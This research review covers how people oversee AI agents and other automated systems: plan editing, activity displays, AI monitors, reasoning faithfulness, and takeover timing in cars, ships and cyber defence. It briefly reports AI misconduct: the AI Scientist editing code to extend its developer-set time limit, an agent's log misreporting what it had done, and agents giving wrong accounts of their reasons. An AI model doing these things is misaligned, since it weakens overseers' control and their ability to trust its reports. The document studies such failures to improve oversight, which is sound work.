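For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from one large technology company. The developers rarely watched their agents work. They set limits and agreed on a plan beforehand, then reviewed the result. This approach was practical partly because they broke their work into small tasks, so it may not suit a six-hour run. When they noticed trouble during a run, they often did so from an indirect sign, such as the agent taking unusually long.

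Reviewing an agent's code after it is written is reasonable if nobody has used the code yet, since the developer can still discard it. Later review is a poor safeguard for actions that cannot be undone, such as emailing a schedule to 12 hospitals.

Developers also took shortcuts when they reviewed the agent's work. They often treated its plan as a true account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that its code was correct. They skimmed its summaries for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent in unfamiliar areas, and one developer had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Another ran the same request through two agents and felt safer when the answers matched.

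These shortcuts save a lot of time, and they work when what the developer checks is closely tied to what matters. The dispatcher could test that every hospital gets a delivery each week, but a schedule built on the wrong journey times would still pass. Of 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code. One participant in Mittal and colleagues' survey now always examines the changes to the files instead of trusting the agent's summary.

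### Editable plans

Some systems have the agent write out a plan before it acts, so that the user can change it while that is still easy. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft research system of this kind, which browses the web and runs code. The user can edit the plan, take over the browser during the task, and approve or refuse actions that the agent can't undo. People who tried it valued being able to edit plans and wanted to approve risky actions such as payments.

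If the agent's plan for the delivery schedule included "remove incomplete records", the dispatcher could ask how many records were incomplete and why. But the agent may not find the missing arrival times until it opens the files, so the dispatcher also has to be able to inspect the plan during the run.

Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PLOVER*, built a system that does this for agents that work by looking at a screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. A repair goes as follows:

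1. The user notices a mistake, or the system detects that the agent's actions are getting nowhere.
2. If the user noticed it, she edits the plan, types an instruction or marks the right spot on a screenshot. Otherwise the system proposes a recovery step.
3. The planner revises only the steps that the agent hasn't carried out yet.
4. The interface shows what has changed, and the agent continues from where it was.

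The screenshot is useful because "you clicked the wrong box" is ambiguous on a form with 30 boxes. Keeping the finished steps also helps keep the agent from redoing the whole task, a common problem with typed corrections.

Venkatesan and colleagues first ran 38 difficult tasks without help, and 26 did not fully succeed. When they repeated those 26 with expert guidance, 23 improved and 17 of those fully succeeded, with an average of about two interventions per task. This is good evidence that a person can repair many failures without starting again, but weaker evidence that an ordinary user would notice them, because the tasks had already failed once and the guidance came from experts. Some tasks might also have improved on a second attempt without help.

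An on-screen plan is informative only while the agent follows it. One of the most common complaints on Reddit was that agents departed from the expected course, so a supervisor also needs to see what the agent has done.

### Layered views of activity

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a free interface that shows each agent as a worker at a desk in a cartoon office. Opening a desk shows that agent's run at several levels of detail. An activity feed separates the agent's reasoning from its tool use, a timeline shows how long each part took, and other tabs show the code it ran and a technical log. The dispatcher might see on the timeline that the agent spent four seconds on the hospitals' opening hours, then open that step to find out why.

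In a test of the AgentGUI interface, eight people answered questions about recorded runs of two research tasks. Each person viewed one task in AgentGUI and the other in an existing dashboard with the same kinds of information.

| | AgentGUI | Existing dashboard | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 90 seconds | 145 seconds | 0.023 |
| Correct answers | 93% | 80% | 0.031 |

Eight people is a very small sample, and the difference in accuracy depends partly on one participant who scored 50% with the dashboard. The other seven averaged about 84% with it. The researchers also told participants where to find the information and asked about specific facts, such as what files the agent had produced. The study therefore shows that people could look things up faster. It didn't test whether they would notice a problem without being asked about it, or do so while the agent was still working.

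Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, came closer to testing this. Their system, Trace2Flow, turns a finished run into a graph, with a box for each step and lines showing which step's results feed into which. Twenty regular users of AI agents judged whether an agent had completed office tasks correctly. They were right in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it. The benefit depended on the error:

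| Error | Caught without the graph | Caught with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of articles went to the wrong places | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The agent never made a separate list of non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent failed to filter out old reviews | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent treated a fictional place as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The graph was most useful when the error changed the graph's structure. One participant saw branches for two lists of books and realised there should have been a third. But someone who doesn't know that a town is fictional won't learn this from a diagram of the steps.

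Every run in the study contained an error, so a participant who rejected everything would have got a perfect score. The graph may have made people better at recognising bad work, or more suspicious of all work. A better test would include some correct runs.

Accuracy also varied with how people checked. Those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, while those who compared different sources, such as the original request and the output, were right in 17 of 23. People chose their own method, so part of that gap may be because more careful people chose to compare sources.

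*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports less encouraging results from three studies of 12 people each, all using Magentic-UI. In one study, people found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process. They often accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. The final design listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With only 12 people, the study could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence is a reason for caution.

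One well-chosen picture is sometimes more useful than a full record. The lead researcher at the biology laboratory plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs over time. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, an earlier step in the analysis has gone wrong. But the plot can look right even when every label is off by one video frame, which happens if an agent doesn't account for one programming language counting from zero and another from one. Similarly, a map of the new schedule would show a van crossing the county twice in a morning, but not the 400 missing journeys.

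### Alerts and summaries tied to evidence

A second AI system can search the agent's record and alert the user to choices she should check. In *Hedwig*'s survey, 11 of the 21 developers preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two more wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The alert should link to its evidence, since the second system can also be wrong. If the second system reports that the agent dropped 400 journeys, the dispatcher should be able to open the line of code that dropped them.

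This also protects her against false reports. In the first Magentic-UI study, a participant believed the agent's log entry that it had added three items to a shopping cart, but the cart in the browser contained two.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark called AgentMonBench to measure how well AI monitors find decisions that a user should verify. It has three tests, all on software and each with 100 cases:

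- SpecGAP deletes several requirements from the description of a program. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the remaining description leaves open, such as how to score unanswered questions.
- SilentSwap changes five behaviours in a program without changing its description or the results of its existing tests. For example, a program that should count only exact matches might now accept answers with a similar meaning.
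- FeedbackTrace uses records of real sessions in which a user objected to something the agent did. The monitor sees only what happened before the objection, and has to identify the decision that prompted it.

Sun and colleagues also developed a method for preparing the record, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. Applied to the log of the dispatcher's agent, it would work like this:

1. Software splits the log into small pieces of evidence, such as one paragraph of a reply, or one command and its result. Each piece keeps its original wording and its location in the log.
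2. The software combines pieces from the same activity into a "behaviour", made up of a demand, an action and a response. The dispatcher asked for journey times, the agent ran code that removed incomplete records, and it replied that the data were ready. (When the input is a program, a behaviour consists of a condition, an operation and a result.)
3. It groups behaviours that share a purpose, such as all those involved in cleaning the records.
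4. It draws arrows between groups where the evidence contains an explicit link. Here, an arrow would run from cleaning the records to estimating the journey times.
5. It arranges the groups for the monitor to read, marking the current one and keeping the behaviours in each group in their original order.
6. A language model acts as the monitor. It compares this material with the dispatcher's instructions and lists the decisions she should check, with the evidence for each.

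The first four steps follow fixed rules and use no language model, so they can't introduce made-up evidence. The monitor's judgement in the last step can still be wrong.

The scores below range from 0 to 1. The first score in each pair is for a monitor that read the original material, and the second is for the same monitor with the graph.

| Monitor | Finding missing requirements (SpecGAP) | Understanding changed behaviour (SilentSwap) | Identifying the decision to verify (FeedbackTrace) |
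|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.456 → 0.505 | 0.598 → 0.598 | 0.480 → 0.493 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.328 → 0.331 | 0.223 → 0.268 | 0.378 → 0.480 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.494 → 0.558 | 0.690 → 0.730 | 0.420 → 0.505 |

The graph helped in most cases, but often not by much. It helped monitors find the right place more than it helped them understand what was there. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the altered code in SilentSwap rose from 0.464 to 0.671, but its score for understanding the alterations did not change. Even with the graph, monitors missed many important decisions, so the dispatcher shouldn't assume that all is well when there is no alert. FeedbackTrace may also overstate how well the monitors perform, because it includes only decisions that a user noticed and objected to.

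AgentMonBench tests AI monitors but does not measure whether they make users more aware of what their agents are doing. Sun and colleagues also added the method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks. In one, data reserved for checking a model had leaked into its training data, which made the model look better than it was. Codex disclosed the leak only when it ran with the monitor. Five selected tasks are not enough to estimate how often the monitor would lead to such disclosures, or how many needless alerts a user would have to read. To find out whether the alerts raise awareness, researchers could give them to half of a group of users, then ask everyone which choices the agent had made and why they mattered.

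### Written reasoning and interpretability tools

The dispatcher can see from the log that the agent dropped 400 journeys, but may also want to know what the agent was trying to achieve. Many agents write out their reasoning as they work. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* and identified visible thoughts, plans and actions as one of six common design patterns. They caution that the benefits depend on whether the written reasoning matches the process that produces the agent's actions.

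An agent's written reasoning often may not reflect how it chose an action. Feng and colleagues cite a 2025 paper, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, and another which found that models struggle to evade monitors when they need written reasoning to do the task. These findings are compatible because the role of the text depends on the task. When a model has to work through a long calculation in writing, the text is part of how it gets the answer, but it may be little more than commentary if the model could choose the same action without writing anything.

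Explanations that an agent gives after acting are even weaker evidence. Passi and Singh call them a poor substitute for reliable records, because they can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues estimated that an agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and explained them just as confidently in those cases. Blandfort and Pawar similarly found that models' descriptions of their own behaviour barely matched what the models did.

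As with a language-model planner, the dispatcher can test an agent's stated reason by having someone change the conditions and rerun the agent. If the agent writes that it removed incomplete records "to improve data quality", but keeps them in a rerun where its program can accept blank entries, data quality probably wasn't the reason.

Interpretability tools examine the network's internal activity rather than relying on the agent's own account. Lou and colleagues propose research into using them to estimate what an agent has noticed, how it has divided up the task and what it thinks the user wants. One technique tests whether the network represents a particular concept. They did not try their proposal on a working agent.

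Finding a concept inside a network also doesn't prove that the concept controls what the agent does. In Guo and colleagues' work on stale context, a classifier could often detect the current value inside a model even when the model answered with an old one. A tool might likewise detect the instruction "keep the refrigerated vans for blood" in an agent that is about to load one with bandages.

For now, actions are better evidence than either reasoning or internal activity. When a system called the AI Scientist hit a time limit set by its developers, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit. A supervisor who sees that edit knows to intervene, whatever explanation the system gives. Written reasoning is still worth checking for leads, because it may reveal an intention before the agent acts on it.

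### Can awareness coexist with loss of oversight?

Lou and colleagues argue that a supervisor and an agent can share an understanding of the task even though the supervisor has lost control of it. They call this "oversight decoupling". Their paper is a commentary and reports no experiment. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A long-running agent keeps revising its plan, and the priorities behind the plan can shift.
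2. The supervisor sees the agent's outputs and the state of the task. She doesn't see its policy, meaning how it weighs its goals and decides when to change course.
3. Coherent outputs lead her to believe that the agent is still doing what she intended.
4. The policy can change without making the outputs look wrong.
5. She can therefore agree with the agent about the state of the task after she has lost control over how it is done.

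The evidence only partly supports the first premise. Agents change their plans, and a vendor's update can change an agent's behaviour between runs. But an agent that departs from its plan may just have made a mistake, and the user studies don't show that the agents' priorities had shifted.

The second premise is true of many current interfaces, but designers can address this. Plover shows changes to the plan, and Trace2Flow shows how the steps fit together, though neither shows how an agent weighs one goal against another.

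Good evidence supports the third premise. Developers treated plans as faithful accounts of the work, and Magentic-UI's users accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable. SilentSwap supports the fourth, since it contains 500 changes in behaviour that existing tests fail to detect. Researchers planted those changes, but the agent that used one fly to represent the group did something similar unprompted.

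Whether the conclusion is surprising depends on what "awareness" covers. The laboratory team knew the agent's task and result but did not at first know its method. If awareness of an AI system includes knowing how it pursues its goal, the team lacked awareness and needed better information. On this reading, Lou and colleagues have shown that people can be aware of an agent's *task* and still lose oversight, which is true but less worrying.

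There is some evidence that a supervisor can be fully aware of what an agent is doing and still be unable to control it. One developer found that an agent that had gone off course didn't recover when given the right context, so the only option was to stop it and start again. A supervisor can also notice a mistake too late to prevent it, as when the agent has already emailed a bad schedule.

To address this version of the problem, Lou and colleagues propose that an agent should need fresh approval before it extends its plan beyond the original task, commits resources irreversibly or passes work to other systems. The dispatcher would then keep control over the emails even if she had stopped watching hours earlier. But her approval is a weak safeguard unless she understands what she is approving. Passi and Singh say this understanding requires both knowledge of the agent and a clear view of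 its work.

None of these studies measured awareness and control together. Researchers could measure both by having an agent change one of its criteria halfway through a long task, for example by starting to ignore journeys with no arrival time. They would question supervisors about the task and the agent at intervals, and record who stopped the agent before it sent anything. Designers should prioritize better displays if most of the supervisors who failed to stop the agent hadn't known about the change, and better controls if most had known.

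## Timescales from seconds to months

A supervisor can know exactly what an agent is about to do and still be too slow to stop it. Whether she has enough time depends on three clocks:

- how fast the system acts
- how soon the harm from a mistake becomes irreversible
- how long a person needs to notice the problem, understand it and decide what to do

She can prevent the harm only if she needs less time than remains when the first sign of trouble appears. The system's own speed often matters less. A software agent can email a hospital in a fraction of a second, but if the email is about a delivery next month, the dispatcher may have weeks to correct it. A loaded tanker turns slowly, yet its crew may lose the chance to avoid a collision minutes before it happens. Some rough, illustrative figures:

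| | The system takes | Harm is hard to undo after | A person needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cyber defence system cuts off a hospital server | Milliseconds | Seconds to minutes | Several minutes |
| A car hands back the steering | Under a second | About 7 seconds | Several seconds |
| A ship turns to avoid a ferry | Minutes | Several minutes | A minute or two |
| An agent drafts a delivery schedule | Six hours | The hospitals act on it | Half an hour |
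| An update changes which routes fail | One night | The first failed delivery | Weeks of experience |

The faster a system acts, the smaller the share of its actions a person can approve. If a system proposes 1,000 actions an hour and each takes 30 seconds to check, every hour of output needs more than eight hours of checking. Keeping a person in the loop to approve each action is therefore practical only when the actions are few and the system can wait. The same agent can need approval for some actions and not others. For example, it might edit drafts freely but wait for approval before it emails anyone.

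### Faster than a person can act

Suppose a malicious program gets into a hospital's network and the number of infected computers doubles every 30 seconds. If an analyst takes five minutes to judge the first alert, one infected computer will have become

2¹⁰ = 1,024

The National Academies committee gives cybersecurity as an example of where an AI system may have to act by itself when time is short. The system detects and responds to attacks in an inner loop, while the analyst works in what the committee calls an outer control loop, changing the system's rules or switching it off.

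Most of her influence comes from limits she sets beforehand. A system that isolates infected computers might have these:

- It may isolate any office laptop, but needs approval to isolate the server that controls drug dispensing.
- It may isolate 50 computers in ten minutes, then needs approval for more.
- Each isolation ends after an hour unless someone extends it.

If the system mistakes a new backup program for an attack and isolates one computer a second, it will cut off 300 computers before an analyst responds five minutes later. If it must wait for her approval after the first 50, it will cut off only those. But in a real attack, the malicious program could keep spreading while the system waited, so the right limit depends on whether isolating healthy computers or letting an attack spread would do more damage.

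The analyst needs to know how fast the system is isolating computers, which rule is responsible, how close the system is to its limits and what will happen if she switches it off. She does not need a message about each isolation. Switching the system off during an attack would remove the only defence fast enough, so she should also be able to suspend one rule and leave the others running. An alarm should sound when the system reaches a limit, because people tend to miss events that are rare, unexpected and inconspicuous.

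Another way to give instructions in advance is a "playbook", a set of adjustable behaviours from which the operator chooses. The committee reports that playbooks reduced workload in research on uncrewed vehicles, even in unpredictable conditions. But it warns that people who give such broad instructions may be less aware of what the system is doing and less likely to notice when they need to step in.

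Some systems act so late that even an outer loop can't help during the event. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control of a fighter when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The committee credits it with saving several lives, though it may also make pilots complacent. Pilots can learn beforehand when it will act and review afterwards why it did, but they can't usefully supervise it in the last second before a crash.

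The committee still lists on-the-loop supervision as an area that needs research, including how to rebuild a person's understanding quickly. Its account of the outer loop is a reasonable judgement about what people can do, but the committee cites no experiment with cyber defenders to support it.

### Seven seconds on a motorway

At 30 metres per second, or 108 km/h, a car covers 210 metres during a seven-second handover. Suppose a stopped vehicle is 210 metres ahead when the car asks its driver to take over. If she can brake at 7 m/s² on a dry road, stopping takes

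30² / (2 × 7) ≈ 64 metres

She therefore has to start braking within the first 146 metres, or 4.9 seconds. On a wet road, where she can brake at only 4 m/s², she has just over three seconds. If she spends two seconds looking up and getting her hands on the wheel, she has about three seconds left to understand the scene if the road is dry and just over one if it is wet.

In conditional automation, the driver can do something else but must take over when the car signals. *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a display could prepare drivers before that signal. For 20 minutes, 34 participants did a visual search task on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself along a British motorway. One group also saw an animated heartbeat on the instrument panel. Its rate rose from 50 to 140 beats a minute as fog thickened, to show growing uncertainty about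 whether the car could cope. In thick fog, the car then signalled for a takeover seven seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle, while another car was passing on the right.

| | With heartbeat | Without | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision during the manoeuvre | 2.77 s | 1.64 s | 0.032 |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² | 0.010 |
| Time to first use of the controls | 2.09 s | 2.36 s | Not significant |

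The display made takeovers safer and smoother but didn't make drivers' first reactions significantly faster. It seems to have worked by directing their attention before the takeover request. As the fog closed in, drivers with the heartbeat display looked at the road more and trusted the car less. Drivers without it could see the same fog but changed neither their attention nor their trust. The heartbeat group also answered more SAGAT questions correctly.

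This took the drivers more effort, and they did less of the search task, even in clear weather, because they had to keep checking whether the number had changed. The experiment also suited the display unusually well, because the heartbeat followed the fog exactly and the failure came when the heartbeat was fastest. If the car had failed on a clear road, a slow heartbeat would have reassured the driver just before she needed to act.

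Research from 2025 and 2026 also treats reaction time as only part of a good takeover. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) assesses takeovers by reaction time, drivers' own ratings and objective measures of quality. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), which studies reminders that combine scent and sound, points out that a fast first input can still lead to a badly coordinated manoeuvre. Its drivers had 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving with no other task, because long periods with little to do can make people sleepy. Sleepy drivers may need a different warning from drivers absorbed in a tablet. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze, in *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, note that researchers often study traffic, side tasks and communication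 separately, although all of them affect a takeover.

### Checking that the driver is watching

With partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. She can't count on seven seconds' notice, because detecting hazards is part of her job. In 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on two fatal crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*. In San Antonio and Philadelphia, Ford Mustang Mach-Es using the hands-free BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. The NTSB found that overreliance on automation contributed to both crashes, and called for driver monitoring that detects distraction better.

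*EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* (Shu, 2026) reports that all new cars sold in the EU must now have a system that warns distracted drivers. In the United States, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that a member of Congress asked the road safety agency to act against misuse of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving systems.

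A camera can detect that a driver's eyes are closed or pointed at her phone, but not whether she understands what she sees. A driver who is looking straight ahead may still wrongly believe that the car will brake for a stopped lorry. Monitoring helps drivers notice what is happening, but their understanding has to come from the display and their training.

The car could also use the camera to decide when and how to warn her. *When Context Dominates* (2026) cites research in which alerts that adapted to the driver's mental state improved takeovers. At 30 metres per second, a distracted driver gains 90 metres if the car warns her three seconds earlier. But the car can do this only if it has already detected that it may need help.

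### When there is time to read reasons

People read about four words a second, so a 60-word explanation takes 15 seconds. A car at motorway speed travels about 450 metres in that time. A ship's officer with five minutes before a turn can read the explanation, look at the radar and still have time to choose another course. But if she supervises four ships that all need a decision in those five minutes, she has only 75 seconds for each.

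The National Academies committee suggests giving long explanations when people have spare capacity, such as before they decide on a recommended plan or in a review afterwards. The time available also depends on when the system presents its proposal. If a ship's system waits until it has planned every detail, the officer may have 30 seconds left, whereas an early notice that the ship will probably turn right for the ferry could give her three minutes.

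A reason is worth reading before a decision only if it could change that decision, so the display should start with the reasons most likely to do so, such as "assumes the ferry will hold its speed". It should also show how long the officer has to answer and what the system will do if she doesn't. An officer who thinks the ship will wait for her may still be reading when it turns by itself. Van de Merwe's study of navigators showed that reasoning on the display can improve understanding but also slow it down, so designers need to time people with the real display instead of estimating reading time from a word count.

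### Interruption, resumption and shift changes

The dispatcher will do other work while her agent spends six hours on a delivery schedule. She has plenty of time in total, but the agent may need her at a moment when she is thinking about something else. Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, describe four methods of interrupting people, which they take from McFarlane:

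- An immediate interruption comes without warning. It suits an agent that has found it is using the wrong patient list.
- With a negotiated interruption, the agent signals that it has a question and the dispatcher chooses when to answer.
- With a mediated interruption, the agent warns her and then interrupts anyway.
- Scheduled interruptions come at regular times, such as on the hour.

Suppose the agent has 12 questions for the dispatcher. Each takes her two minutes to answer, and she needs five minutes after each interruption to get back into her own work. Answering them one at a time takes 84 minutes in total, while answering them in three batches takes 39. But batching means the agent must either wait for an answer or continue on a guess. It can safely guess the colour of a chart, but it should ask straight away before committing the only refrigerated van.

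When an operator returns to an agent's work, she has to recall what she knew about it. "Approve route 7?" is a poor question after four hours away. A better message is "You asked me to keep refrigerated vans for blood. Route 7 needs one for vaccines, which would delay blood to one hospital by 20 minutes. I have not booked it." She can answer this without reading the log, though she should be able to open the evidence. A list of what has changed since she last looked would also help, because a summary of the whole run makes her search for the new part.

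A shift change is harder because the next dispatcher has no earlier knowledge to recover. The National Academies committee notes that people who join a team at different times and on different shifts need frequent and efficient updating. The agent can list its completed steps and outstanding questions, but it may have no record that the first dispatcher doubts its map, or that she phoned a hospital and promised an early delivery. She has to pass these on herself, and should mark which of the agent's assumptions are provisional, or the next shift may take them as settled. The new dispatcher can then say what she expects the agent to do next, so that the two of them can catch any misunderstanding before the first goes home. Bainbridge's operators dealt with much the same problem on their own initiative, by coming in before their shifts began.

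Over months, operators can also lose skills they no longer use. The committee describes research in which periods of manual work improved people's engagement and helped them keep their skills. For example, the dispatcher could plan every Friday's routes herself. This takes time each week, and she would probably skip it most often when she was busy, so the rota should include it.

### Endsley and Miller on when to inform people

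Endsley and Christopher Miller, another human factors researcher, disagree about when operators should get the information they need. The National Academies committee's review includes both positions and leaves the question open.

Endsley argues that operators of learning systems have a greater need for a display of the system's current state and abilities, because their mental models easily go out of date. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, she accepts that people making real-time decisions have no time for complex explanations. She also recommends refresher training, but claims that training alone can't keep up with changes in the system.

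Miller argues that organisations often automate a task because people are too busy to do it, and that those people are also too busy to study a display about it. He concludes that operators should get most of their understanding beforehand, through training, planning and briefings, or afterwards, through debriefings and reviews.

With an agreed plan, a person can know a lot about what an agent is doing without a display. If the dispatcher and her agent have agreed that it will clean the records until ten and then estimate journey times until noon, she knows at eleven what it is doing, why, and what comes next. The agent only needs to report departures from the plan. But if it fails to report one, she will be confident but mistaken about what it is doing.

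There is good evidence that debriefing helps human teams. A meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) found that it improved performance by about 25% on average. People in a debriefing can ask one another what they knew and why they acted, but an AI system's account of its own reasons may be wrong. A review of an AI system therefore needs its logs and test results as well as its explanations.

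Two cases show where each argument is stronger. In both, an update overnight has changed what the system can do.

The car could follow temporary lane markings at roadworks until yesterday, but now it can't, and the driver doesn't know. Miller is right that seven seconds is too short to explain this to her, and a notice before she set off would have been better. But she may have forgotten the notice before reaching the roadworks, or the manufacturer may not have known about the change. In either case, a display that showed falling confidence half a minute earlier would make her look up.

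Kunze and colleagues' experiment supports Endsley here, since people used the display despite a demanding side task. It also partly supports Miller. Participants learned what the heartbeat meant before they drove, and monitoring it took effort. They could also neglect the search task without consequences, while a commander directing three other vehicles could not neglect those vehicles so safely.

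The update has made the cyber defence system treat the hospital's new backup program as an attack. The first mistaken isolation takes milliseconds, so no display could help the analyst stop it. As Miller would expect, limits set in advance will contain the damage, and a review will show why it happened. But nobody planned for this mistake, so the analyst needs a live display to see that the system has isolated 50 computers under one rule, all of which were running backups. Miller's argument is therefore stronger for single actions, while Endsley's is stronger for patterns that last long enough for someone to respond.

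An experiment could test these two positions by giving operators a briefing, a live display or both, changing the system for half of them, and varying how busy they are. If Endsley is right, the display should help most when the system has changed. If Miller is right, its benefit should shrink as operators get busier. Both could be right, in which case busy operators whose system has changed would be worst off, and the best remedy might be to give them fewer systems to supervise.

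### Continuous, sequential or on demand

During the work, a system can inform people through a continuous display, which is always visible; a sequential display, which presents information in stages; or an on-demand display, which appears only when someone requests it.

Gerber and colleagues compared ways of conveying a self-driving car's uncertainty in a driving simulator. The 215 participants watched entertaining videos on a head-up display while the car drove itself. One group saw only the video. Another also saw bars beside it that grew and changed from green to red as the car's uncertainty increased. For a third group, a "check environment" message replaced the picture when uncertainty was high, while the sound continued. The fourth group had both the bars and the interruptions.

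The interruptions led people to alternate between the video and the road for a while afterwards. This effect was stronger when the bars warned of each interruption in advance. Without interruptions, people monitored worse with the bars than without them. The experiment measured where people looked and how usable they found the displays, so it doesn't show whether they would have taken over more safely.

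A continuous display helped Kunze and colleagues' drivers but not these, possibly because the screen in Kunze and colleagues' study also interrupted drivers by flashing red for half a second whenever the heart rate rose. Another possible reason is that a video is harder to look away from than a search task. In Helldin and colleagues' driving experiment, people with a seven-bar uncertainty display looked away from the road for longer but took over faster than those without one. So a continuous display can work, but it is a poor choice if it depends on people checking it. In his doctoral thesis, Alexander Kunze warns that drivers busy with something else will probably miss changes on displays that they have to look at directly.

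Gerber's combined design is also some evidence for presenting information in sequence, because the bars came before the interruption and made it more effective. A car could extend the sequence by first showing that its uncertainty is rising, then asking the driver to take over because of a stopped vehicle, and giving the full explanation after she has parked. The steps have to fit the time available, since a driver with seven seconds to respond can't go through three screens before learning that a lorry is in her lane.

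Information on demand is easiest to justify when people have minutes or hours. In the vehicle-choice experiments, it took less time than making people step through everything, but many participants seldom asked for the fuller display. For the six-hour schedule, the dispatcher could always see the agent's current step on one line, be interrupted before the agent makes any booking it can't cancel, and open the full log whenever she wants.
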